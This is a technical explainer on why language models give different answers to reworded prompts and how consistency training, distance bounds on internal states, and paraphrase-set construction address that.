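# Training language models for consistent internal states across prompt variants

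## What a prompt variant changes inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next piece. It writes an answer by repeatedly picking a piece, adding it to the text and recomputing the probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. The probabilities depend on the exact characters of the prompt, so two requests with the same meaning can produce different answers, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. Consistency training, one family of remedies, is any training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on related prompts, or between the internal computations that produce them.

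### One question in two wordings

Take "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" The correct response to both is Canberra. Before the model does anything, a program called a tokenizer cuts each question into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A typical tokenizer would cut them like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
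|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | What | is | the | capital | of | Australia | ? | |
| Second wording | Which | city | serves | as | Australia | 's | capital | ? |

The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of some thousands of numbers that it learned in training. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of such layers. Within a layer, an attention step brings information into a position from the positions before it, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for everything the layer computes:

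$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t})$$

The vectors at all layers and positions together make up the model's internal state. Only the last layer's vector at the final position feeds directly into the next token. The model turns that vector into a score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, $p(v) = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. The first wording might give "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, and the second might give them 0.6 and 0.4. Software can then take the most probable token (deterministic decoding, or temperature zero) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

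The two questions differ in length, so it is hard to say which internal states to compare. At position 6 the first has "Australia" and the second has "'s". Matching by word instead of by position number helps only a little, because each position receives information only from the tokens before it. "Australia" follows "capital" in one question and precedes it in the other, so even an ideal model would have different vectors there. Researchers therefore have to define which positions count as equivalent. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati et al., 2025) used the last layer's vector just before the first answer token, where the model has processed the whole prompt and has the same task for either variant. When a variant consists of the original question with extra text in front, the shared words can also be aligned token by token. Misalignment seems to matter in practice. *Understanding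 the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) tested seven kinds of modification on eleven models and found that sensitivity was more likely when more of the tokens were misaligned.

A prompt variant is any version of a request that is meant to leave the correct response unchanged. With "What is the capital of Australia?" as the reference prompt, the version that supplies the target, there are four kinds to keep apart:

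- A paraphrase uses other words: "Which city serves as Australia's capital?"
- A format change keeps the words and alters the layout: "QUESTION: What is the capital of Australia? || ANSWER:"
- A typing error damages the spelling: "What is the captial of Austrlia?" The tokenizer usually breaks a misspelt word into several odd fragments.
- An irrelevant cue adds text that should not matter: "I think it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" This makes a cued prompt.

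Whether a given variant really does leave the correct response unchanged is an assumption, and somebody has to check it.

### Consistent and wrong

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Output consistency is agreement between the answers, or the answer probabilities, that a model gives to different variants. Representation consistency is the closeness of the internal states that those variants produce. Here are four imaginary models on the five versions of the Australian question:

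| Model | Reference | Paraphrase | Format | Typing error | Cue | Accuracy | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | 100% | 1.0 |
| B | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | 0% | 1.0 |
| C | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | 80% | 0.6 |
| D | Sydney | Melbourne | Sydney | Perth | Sydney | 0% | 0.3 |

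The last column is the chance that two different variants, picked at random, receive the same answer. If $V$ variants of one item produce answer $c$ a total of $n_c$ times, then

$$P = \frac{1}{V(V-1)} \sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)$$

For model C, agreement is $(4 \times 3)/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$. Averaging over items gives the agreement for a whole test. Model B is perfectly consistent but always wrong, so it has the same accuracy as model D and differs only in the agreement column. The table does not show whether a model has representation consistency, because model B could go through five quite different internal states and still answer "Sydney" each time.

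Real models do behave like model B. Hejabi and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Agreement across prompt formats was 85%, but the mean F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and balances missed cases against false alarms, was 11. That is about what one would expect from a model that gives the same label nearly all the time.

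The older measure of the problem is the spread, which is accuracy under the best format minus accuracy under the worst. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) recounts the widely quoted finding by Sclar and colleagues of spreads of up to 76 percentage points after changing only such things as separators, capital letters and spacing. Because a single unusual format can determine the spread, Hejabi and colleagues prefer the standard deviation across formats. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) also uses a standard deviation, calculated for each question over three wordings and put on a logarithmic scale. Converted back to an accuracy scale of 0 to 1, the average on mathematics questions was about 0.03 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison is biased against Llama because Choi built the test from questions on which that model had been inconsistent.

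### How much current models vary

Rewording a prompt still changes how 2026 models behave, sometimes by a lot. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a hundred short tasks that set an exact word count for the answer. They changed only the sentence that stated the count. The eleven models in the main comparison complied 49.2% of the time under "Answer using exactly N words" but 18.7% of the time under "Use no word count except N", and Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth.

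Bad English alone probably doesn't explain the result for the second sentence. In a control with nine of the models, a plain affirmative sentence that put the number at the end lowered compliance by 18.2 points. All five human annotators read another version, "Your answer should have no length other than N words", as demanding an exact count, and compliance still fell by 12.2 points. Two separate runs of the plain wording scored 49.5% and 49.2%, so chance explains little of the difference. However, Zhan and colleagues switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning and capped the main runs at 120 tokens, and a model with room to count its words might do better. The effect of a wording also depends on the rule. When the rule concerned JSON, a machine-readable data format, the "avoid" wording scored highest.

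Averages can hide most of the instability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, the newest from 2025, on paraphrased factual and mathematical questions under deterministic decoding. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points, but in the worst case 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. Sadrieh's thesis offers an explanation. Across four models, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between phrasing and example, which means that the same phrasing helps on some questions and hurts on others, and these effects cancel out in the average.

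In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on about twenty rewordings of each problem. On average, the share of problems solved under at least one wording exceeded the share solved under every wording by 74.7 points. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of school mathematics problems as originally written, but 38.2% under every wording. The 74.7-point gap isn't directly comparable to Sclar's 76, which is a spread between two formats, because the gap between "at least one" and "every" can grow but not shrink as wordings are added. Some rewordings also removed content or added ambiguity, and another language model decided, with no human check, which ones preserved the answer. It is therefore safer to treat 74.7 as an upper limit.

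Paraphrasing a prompt sometimes changes the format of a model's answer but not its judgement. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight open models to sort news items into four categories and reply in JSON. For Qwen2.5-7B, one paraphrase cut the share of replies containing usable JSON from 98.6% to 31.2%, while the chosen categories stayed largely the same. A pipeline that feeds such replies into other software would still fail.

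*DoubtBench* (November 2026) provides similar evidence. It presented 330 tasks in three forms each, and correctness matched across all three forms 81.3% of the time. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 decision problems with reworded versions and detected no reliable shift in the behaviour of four models. However, that finding concerns overall rates, and Faghih and colleagues observed steady rates despite many individual flips.

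### The part that is only noise

With sampling switched on, a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so any comparison of two wordings also picks up this variation. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew fifty responses per model to each of a hundred open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. In 79% of cases the average similarity between responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8, against 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. Someone who took one response to each of two paraphrases and found a similarity of, say, 0.8 could not tell whether the wording had mattered. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues more generally that studies that take a single sample per prompt tend to overestimate the effect of the prompt.

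The remedy is to measure the noise and subtract it. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this for 25 models used to grade or compare texts. Each model judged the same items twice under one instruction and once under a reworded version. Claude Opus 4.7, rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, gave the same rating in 91.6% of cases when the instruction was identical and in 73.6% when it was reworded. Ratings therefore differed in about 26% of cases after rewording, but roughly a third of that was noise, so the rewording itself accounts for 18 percentage points.

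DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself 67.0% of the time when the prompt was identical and 61.6% when it was reworded. The gap of about 5 points is weak evidence of robustness, because a judge that contradicts itself a third of the time on the same prompt has little agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret any case where agreement on the identical prompt is below 90%. In the remaining cases, rewording reduced agreement by 18 points on coherence, 6 on factual accuracy, 5 on which of two responses is better and 3 on which of two passages is more relevant.

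Their design also addresses an objection from Hua and colleagues, who attribute much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring that marks valid answers wrong. A judge picks from a handful of labels, so this kind of scoring error should rarely occur.

Deterministic decoding removes the random draw, so the model gives one answer to each wording. But when two answers are almost equally probable, a trivial change in wording can change which one it gives.

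The effect of an irrelevant cue should be compared with that of an ordinary paraphrase as well as with sampling noise, because adding a cue also changes the wording, which might shift the answer just as much. *Compared to What?* (2026) made both comparisons for altered medical prompts. Of 14 effects that exceeded sampling noise, 12 were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing alone.

### Distances, and the loss that training reduces

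Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, which shifts its weights a little. The loss is the number this training is meant to reduce. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources fine-tuning needs by freezing the original weight matrix $W$ and training only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it to give $W + BA$.

Penalising a difference requires measuring it, and three measures apply to probabilities. Let $p$ be the distribution for the first wording, with 0.9 on Canberra and 0.1 on Sydney, and let $q$ be the distribution for the second, with 0.6 on Canberra and 0.4 on Sydney.

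- Cross-entropy, with a single target token, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. For "Canberra" it is 0.11 under the first wording and 0.51 under the second.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, measures how badly $q$ stands in for $p$. Direction matters: here it is 0.23 one way and 0.31 the other.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$. Here it is 0.06.

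Both wordings favour Canberra, so under deterministic decoding observed agreement would be perfect, and yet all three measures register a difference.

Internal states are vectors, so comparing them requires other measures. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. Squared distance, $\lVert a-b\rVert^2$, sums the squared differences between their entries, so it also depends on their lengths. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum, but their squared distance is 5.

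Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write consistency training in a general form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[\, d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big) \right]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting it, $f_\theta$ is a quantity computed by a model with weights $\theta$, $d$ is a distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests and pairs of presentations. Using the formula requires choosing where the variants come from, which quantity to compare, which distance to use and how to enforce agreement. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), activation consistency training (ACT) and Hejabi and colleagues' Flip-Flop Consistency show how much these choices can vary.

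| Choice | BCT | ACT | Flip-Flop Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variants | Reference prompt and cued prompt | Reference prompt and cued prompt | Several templates for the same item |
| Quantity compared | Text of the response | Residual stream on the prompt | Probabilities of the answer tokens |
| Distance | Cross-entropy | Straight-line distance between vectors | Cross-entropy, KL and Jensen–Shannon |
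| Enforcement | Train on the model's own reference response | Pull the cued state toward a fixed copy of the reference state | Pull the other variants toward the confident majority |

The general formula does not include the correct answer. Model B answers Sydney all five times, so it already satisfies any version that compares only the final answers, and training would not change it. With a version that compares internal states, training could still make model B's states more alike, but this would not change its answer from Sydney to Canberra. Comparing states also assumes that bringing two states closer brings the answers closer, which holds only within a bound that depends on the model.

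## Why closer internal states should give closer answers

That bound comes from *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, by Yang Liu and Chenhui Chu of Kyoto University. They treat a language model as a mathematical function of its internal state and argue that if rewording a prompt moves the state only slightly, the probability of the next token should also change only slightly. They use a Taylor expansion and one inequality to show this.

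### Deriving the bound

Let $h_0$ be the state at a chosen layer for the reference prompt, $h_1$ the state at the same layer for a variant, and $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. The layers above turn a state $h$ into a probability $p(y \mid h)$ for a chosen next token $y$, such as "Canberra". Let $g(h) = \log p(y \mid h)$. We want to limit how far $g(h_1)$ can be from $g(h_0)$.

The gradient $\nabla g(h_0)$ is a vector with one entry for each entry of the state. Each entry gives the rate at which $g$ changes when that part of the state changes and the rest stays put. A first-order Taylor expansion uses these rates to extrapolate in a straight line from $h_0$:

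$$g(h_1) = g(h_0) + \nabla g(h_0)\cdot \Delta h + R$$

The remainder $R$ is whatever the straight line misses. For a smooth function it shrinks with the square of the distance, so for two very close states it can be dropped. That leaves a dot product, which equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$g(h_1) - g(h_0) \approx \lVert \nabla g(h_0) \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert \cos\theta$$

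A cosine is never above 1 or below −1, which gives the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and with it the bound:

$$\lvert g(h_1) - g(h_0) \rvert \lesssim \lVert \nabla g(h_0) \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

For instance, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 2, the log probability can change by at most about 0.2, enough to lower a probability from 0.9 to 0.74. Activation consistency training aims to reduce the distance.

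### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model's final state is two numbers, $(a, b)$, and its vocabulary has two tokens, Canberra and Sydney. Canberra's score is $a$ and Sydney's is always 0, so the probability of Canberra is $e^a/(e^a+1)$. The reference prompt produces the state (2.2, 1), where the gradient of this probability is about (0.1, 0).

| State of the variant | Distance from reference | Probability of Canberra | Change in log probability | Limit from the bound |
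|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.89 | −0.010 | 0.010 |
| (2.2, 4) | 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| (−0.8, 1) | 3 | 0.31 | −1.07 | 0.30 |

Raising $b$ by 3 has no effect, because neither score depends on $b$. Lowering $a$ by 3 moves the state the same distance but makes Sydney the more likely answer.

Lowering $a$ by 3 also breaks the supposed limit, since 1.07 is more than three times 0.30. The bound uses the gradient at the starting point, where the model is confident and its probabilities barely respond to small changes. The gradient gets steeper along the way, which the linear approximation doesn't account for. So the inequality is reliable only for nearby states, and Liu and Chu list this approximation among their limitations.

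A stricter version holds at any distance. It replaces the gradient at one point with a Lipschitz constant, a number that the gradient's length never exceeds anywhere. In the example that number is 1, so a move of 3 can change the log probability by at most 3. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, build on this version but caution that some mappings inside language models may have no such constant. They also point out that random typing errors and format changes don't necessarily cancel out on average and can push a model's scores consistently to one side, which a distance does not measure.

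Real models seem to have flat regions with steep edges. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the state at an early layer toward various directions, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the second-to-last layer changed. Small rotations had little effect, but larger ones had a large effect. The most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive. Directions with a recognisable meaning, such as the average difference between sentences about "he" and sentences about "she", had more effect than random ones. A prompt variant that moves the state in a meaningful direction is therefore likely to change the answer more than the distance moved would suggest.

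### What Liu and Chu measured

Liu and Chu put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests into twelve templates, and added 500 open-ended instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They ran eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, none larger than 4 billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B, on the school science questions of the ARC Challenge, the distance between the states for two templates grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank with depth, but not by enough to offset this growth, so the bound rose, as it did in every other model and on every other dataset.

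They contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier in which pictures of the same class move closer together through much of the network. They conclude that language models disperse equivalent prompts instead of clustering them.

The ResNet and language-model distances aren't directly comparable, because the ResNet vectors were scaled to length 1 before measuring and the language-model vectors were not. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 4.5 apart if each has length 10, and 67 apart if each has length 150. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) examined the last-token states of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Vector lengths and the distances between passages both grew from layer to layer, while average cosine similarity stayed roughly flat. Unrelated texts therefore also move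 apart in raw distance, so a rise from 0 to 70 is little evidence about paraphrases in particular.

This problem affects the bound less than the distance. Most transformers rescale a vector before a layer uses it, so doubling the vectors' lengths should roughly halve the gradient. In some GPT-2 and Pythia models, the distance drops suddenly at certain layers and the gradient jumps at the same point, as one would expect from a change of scale alone. But a bound that rises with depth is still hard to interpret. The actual difference in log probability between two prompts is the same whichever layer is used to calculate the bound, so a rising bound doesn't mean that the answers are becoming less similar.

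Two other results support the argument more directly. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore, but each family had only two or three models. PromptSensiScore is an existing measure, and here it is the share of template pairs where the model answers correctly with one template and incorrectly with the other. In the second result, replacing one prompt's state with the other's at a single layer reduced the difference in log probability but did not remove it, presumably because later layers still use unaltered vectors from other positions.

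Liu and Chu also found that, in most cases, typing errors moved the state furthest, followed by formatting changes such as extra spaces and stray punctuation, and then paraphrases. They attribute this order to how badly each change disrupts the tokens. GPT-5.4 made the paraphrases by replacing one to three words, so restructuring the whole sentence might well move the state further. It is unclear whether changing the token order matters more than swapping in a synonym, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other.

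In the last experiment, Liu and Chu examined what drives the scores, or logits, that a model gives to tokens. They fitted a regression that predicts the score from the template and the question, then divided the variation between the two. Templates explained more of the variation than questions in every model except the two smaller versions of GPT-2. The question should determine the answer, but there are two harmless explanations for part of the templates' effect. First, adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a template can shift scores without affecting the answer. Second, some of the twelve templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a letter, while others only list the options. After a template that only lists the options, a model could reasonably begin with "The" instead of "B".

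This resembles the objection about rigid scoring in *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that modern models are more robust to templates than people had thought. None of Liu and Chu's eleven models is close to the current frontier, so the size of their effects may not carry over, but the derivation doesn't depend on that size.

### Different states with the same answer

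If two prompts produced the same final vector, their next-token probabilities would be equal. However, *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites a result that, almost surely, no two prompts map to the same state. A small distance between states therefore guarantees nearly equal answers only as that distance approaches zero, and how small it must be depends on the gradient.

Internal states don't have to be close for answers to be close. Ignoring the rescaling just before this step, the final scores are a matrix $W$ times the final state, so a change $\delta$ in the state changes the scores by exactly $W\delta$. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) concludes that a change confined to directions that $W$ maps nearly to zero will barely move the output, however large it is. The number $b$ in the example above was an extreme case of this.

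A model can also process two prompts differently and still give the same output. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) breaks a model's output down into contributions from combinations of input words. When a small change to the prompt left the output the same, 60–80% of the important combinations were unstable. This is indirect evidence about internal states, because the method works from how the output depends on the words, but it counts against the idea that equal answers require equal processing.

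The distance between internal states is more informative when researchers measure it only along the few directions that carry the answer. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) compared audio and image versions of the same item in models that accept both. Along those directions, the two states were typically 1.9 to 5.3 times farther apart when the model's answers disagreed than when they agreed.

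Cosine similarity can also mislead in the other direction, making states look close when their predictions differ. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words such as "bank" in two contexts, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-32B. The two states were most distinct in the middle layers and became more similar again in the late ones, but the predictions differed most in the final layers. Transplanting a late state from one context into the other also transferred its predictions. Since they kept only pairs with clearly different predictions, the informative result is that cosine similarity failed to reveal the difference. This doesn't contradict Liu and Chu's bound, because states with high cosine similarity can still be far apart and the gradient may be steep.

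### Do paraphrases draw together without consistency training?

Evidence from a much larger model conflicts with Liu and Chu's claim that language models do not cluster equivalent prompts. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) gave about 2,000 English sentences and a paraphrase of each to DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They checked whether sentences whose states were close neighbours had paraphrases whose states were also close neighbours, a measure that ignores the overall growth in vector length. Similarity was low in the early layers, high in the central ones and clearly lower again only at the very last. In a separate test at the best layer, the correct paraphrase was among the three closest candidates for 85% of sentences. Two smaller models gave broadly similar results. The sentences were statements of at most ten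 words, not requests, so the finding may not extend to long prompts.

Studies of actual instructions support the same conclusion. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) had Llama3-8B-Instruct read stories under one prompt about their topic and another about their emotion, then fitted a transformation from one set of internal states to the other. A transformation fitted with one wording of the emotion prompt also worked for other wordings, except in the earliest layers. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) reports high cosine similarity in the final layers between inputs that differed in word order or language, but it included only items that the model answered correctly in both forms. It therefore left out the items where the wording changed the answer, which consistency training is meant to fix.

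So states for paraphrases probably are closer together than states for unrelated text, but this may reflect shared subject matter rather than exact meaning. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) used pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, where only some of the pairs have the same meaning. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" would not. Deng scored each method by how often it ranks a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. Comparing the last-token states of separately processed sentences scored roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. When the model read both sentences together, a simple classifier on its internal state scored 0.90 to 0.96. Acevedo and colleagues used a much easier test, because their wrong candidates were unrelated sentences. If Deng's result holds for prompts, the distance between two states is a poor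 guide to whether the requests are equivalent.

There is also some evidence that answers diverge in the later layers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) traces one question and its paraphrase through a model's layers. In the later layers, the model increasingly favours the correct answer for the original but shifts toward a wrong one for the paraphrase. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving a prompt underspecified had only a marginal effect on internal representations and that the effects emerged in the final layers. If this is typical, a method that matches only the middle layers could leave in place the difference that changes the answer.

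The middle layers do carry some information, however. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained classifiers to predict, before the model generated anything, which physics questions it would answer differently when reworded. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, a classifier that read states about two-thirds of the way up a Qwen model scored 0.76, while one that saw only the text of the prompt scored 0.65. In a DeepSeek model, a classifier that used the spread of states across the rewordings scored 0.70. Distance between states therefore helps predict which answers will change, but it is far from enough to predict them reliably.

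## Which prompts should count as equivalent

Every consistency method starts from a set of prompts that someone has decided should get the same response, then trains the model to make its answers or internal states more similar across them. Training can't correct mistakes in the set. If two of the questions have different correct answers, training lowers the loss by teaching the model to ignore the difference between them.

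### The same correct response

A definition that suits training has to be relative to a task. Let $P^*_T(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of correct responses $y$ to prompt $x$ in task $T$. Two prompts are equivalent for that task if the distributions are equal:

$$x \sim_T x' \iff P^*_T(\cdot \mid x) = P^*_T(\cdot \mid x')$$

For the question about Australia's capital, all the probability is on one answer, Canberra. A request to name a desert animal has many correct answers, and a reworded version is equivalent if it allows the same answers with the same probabilities.

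The star means that the distribution comes from the people who set the task. It can't come from the model's own answers, because a model that gave the same answer to every prompt would then make all prompts equivalent. The answers can serve as a test once someone has fixed the set of equivalent prompts. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) set a limit in advance on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's answers to paraphrases. At least 93.8% of cases stayed within it, while changes to the evidence in the prompt moved the answers in the expected direction.

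Whether a change preserves equivalence depends on what the user wants, as six common changes show:

| Change to the prompt | Correct response stays the same | Correct response changes |
|---|---|---|
| More polite wording | A factual question | A request for a reply in the user's own tone |
| "I'm a nurse" | A question about Australia's capital | A question about drug doses, where a nurse needs other details than a patient |
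| "Reply in JSON" | Only the content counts | Other software has to read the reply |
| A negation | "Isn't Canberra the capital?" for "Is Canberra the capital?" | "Which of these cities is not a capital?" |
| "I think it's Sydney" | The user wants the fact | The user wants feedback on the guess |
| British for American English | "Lift" for "elevator" | "What is on the first floor?", which is one storey higher in Britain |

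Which prompts should count as equivalent also depends on what the training compares. Faghih and colleagues included polite, casual and confident versions of each question in their sets, which was reasonable because they recorded only whether an answer was right. If a method trained on the full text of responses used the same sets, it would teach the model to answer casual and formal questions in the same tone.

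### Small changes add up

A simpler definition would be that prompts are equivalent when they are close in meaning. It fails on a chain like this one:

1. What is the capital of Australia?
2. What is the chief city of Australia?
3. What is the leading city of Australia?
4. What is the biggest city of Australia?

A reader might accept each question as a fair rewording of the one before, but the correct answer changes from Canberra to Sydney over the four questions. Having the same correct response is transitive, so if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Closeness in meaning isn't transitive, because if each rewording moves the meaning by at most $\varepsilon$ on some scale, $n$ rewordings can move it by $n\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ only means that the same shift takes more rewordings. A loss that compares neighbouring questions reaches zero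 only when all four get the same answer, so training on these pairs pushes the model to answer at least one of them wrongly.

Experiments in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own output differ on how far the meaning drifts. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that repeated rounds of translation distorted the information in documents. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), some chains of rephrasings kept drifting while others settled into short cycles. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that for most models, similarity to the original text fell at the first paraphrase and then held roughly steady. However, an overall similarity score could easily miss a change as small as "leading" to "biggest". Faghih and colleagues took the safer approach of checking every variant against the reference prompt instead of against the previous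 variant.

### Building the set

The most controlled method is to write a few fixed templates and insert each item into them. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) used five wordings for each type of fact. A person can check five sentences by hand, and that check covers thousands of items. But templates vary much less than what real users write. They can also change the task by accident, as when only some of Liu and Chu's templates required a letter as the answer.

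Adding a removable cue to a reference prompt, as bias-augmented and activation consistency training both do, is nearly as controlled. The researcher knows exactly which words are extra, so they don't need to compare the meanings of two different sentences. They only need to judge whether the cue is irrelevant, and the table above shows that "I think it's Sydney" is sometimes relevant.

Paraphrases written by a language model are much more varied, but more of them are wrong. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the candidates, with hints such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive voice. They dropped any candidate that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since it would test very little. The same model then judged whether the candidate and the original asked for the same information. Finally, a smaller model checked for entailment in both directions.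 One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so entailment both ways is a reasonable stand-in for having the same meaning.

Other projects restrict which paraphrases they use. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) told the paraphrasing model to avoid negations and kept the answer options in their original order. *Say It Another Way* (2025) based its paraphrases on categories from linguistics and on language typical of real users, and kept only those that passed three checks. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) rejected any paraphrase of a mathematics problem whose numbers differed from the original's. That rule is easy to apply and catches a 12 changed to a 21, but it misses a change from "at least 12" to "more than 12".

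Choi took more of a risk with RoParQ by not checking whether each paraphrase kept the meaning of its question. Two models wrote the paraphrases, and Choi dropped questions of fewer than ten words because even minor rewording can change their meaning. Choi took similar accuracy on the three wordings as a sign that the paraphrases were good, but similar averages can hide many changes on individual questions. Selecting for questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered inconsistently probably raised the share of faulty paraphrases in the final set, because a paraphrase that changes the question can cause inconsistent answers.

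### How often automatic checks are wrong

The error rate depends heavily on the checker and the difficulty of the pairs. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) compared two checkers on 400 hand-labelled items, most of them short. An entailment model was right on 85% and GPT-4 on 98%. On the harder and more varied pairs of *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), the best simple prompt for a language model had an average error of 20.9%. In some cases, merely putting the verb in the passive misled Llama 3 under every prompt tried. Current models probably do better than these older ones.

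A small checker can be much worse. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained guard models, which score whether a chatbot's response is safe, to give paraphrases of a response the same score. They used Qwen 1.5 4B to write and filter the paraphrases, and tested the filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Pairs rated at least 4 out of 5 counted as good. The filter accepted 301 pairs, but 108 of them were rated lower, so its precision (the share of accepted pairs that were good) was 64%. It also missed 43% of the good pairs. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised precision to 92%, but the filter then found just 6.5% of the good pairs.

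The share of faulty training pairs may be well below a third, because only a quarter of the test pairs met the standard, while most paraphrases that a model generates to preserve meaning presumably do. If nine in ten candidates were good and the filter made errors at the same rates as in the test, about 98% of the pairs it accepted would be good. The true share is probably lower, because a failed paraphrase resembles the original far more than a random sentence does and is harder to reject.

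Faghih and colleagues checked their pipeline against five human annotators on about 1,250 pairs. Agreement ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets. It was lowest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Requiring a second model to approve each paraphrase raised agreement on GSM8K from 92.4% to about 97.7%.

They conclude that stricter filtering left their findings intact, which holds for the general pattern but less so for the strongest models. They measured how often the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across paraphrases. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, this rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3-8B. For the two GPT models, the change amounts to about a dozen questions each, so chance may explain part of it. Still, one would expect this pattern, because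 faulty paraphrases account for a growing share of the remaining inconsistency as models become more consistent.

Agreement between language models is weaker evidence of equivalence than agreement with people. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged 92% to 98% of paraphrased reasoning to be equivalent to the original. But *SPARTA* (2025) found that language models often approve paraphrases that have become very long or read like riddles. It argues that the instruction "same meaning" is too broad for a reliable automatic check.

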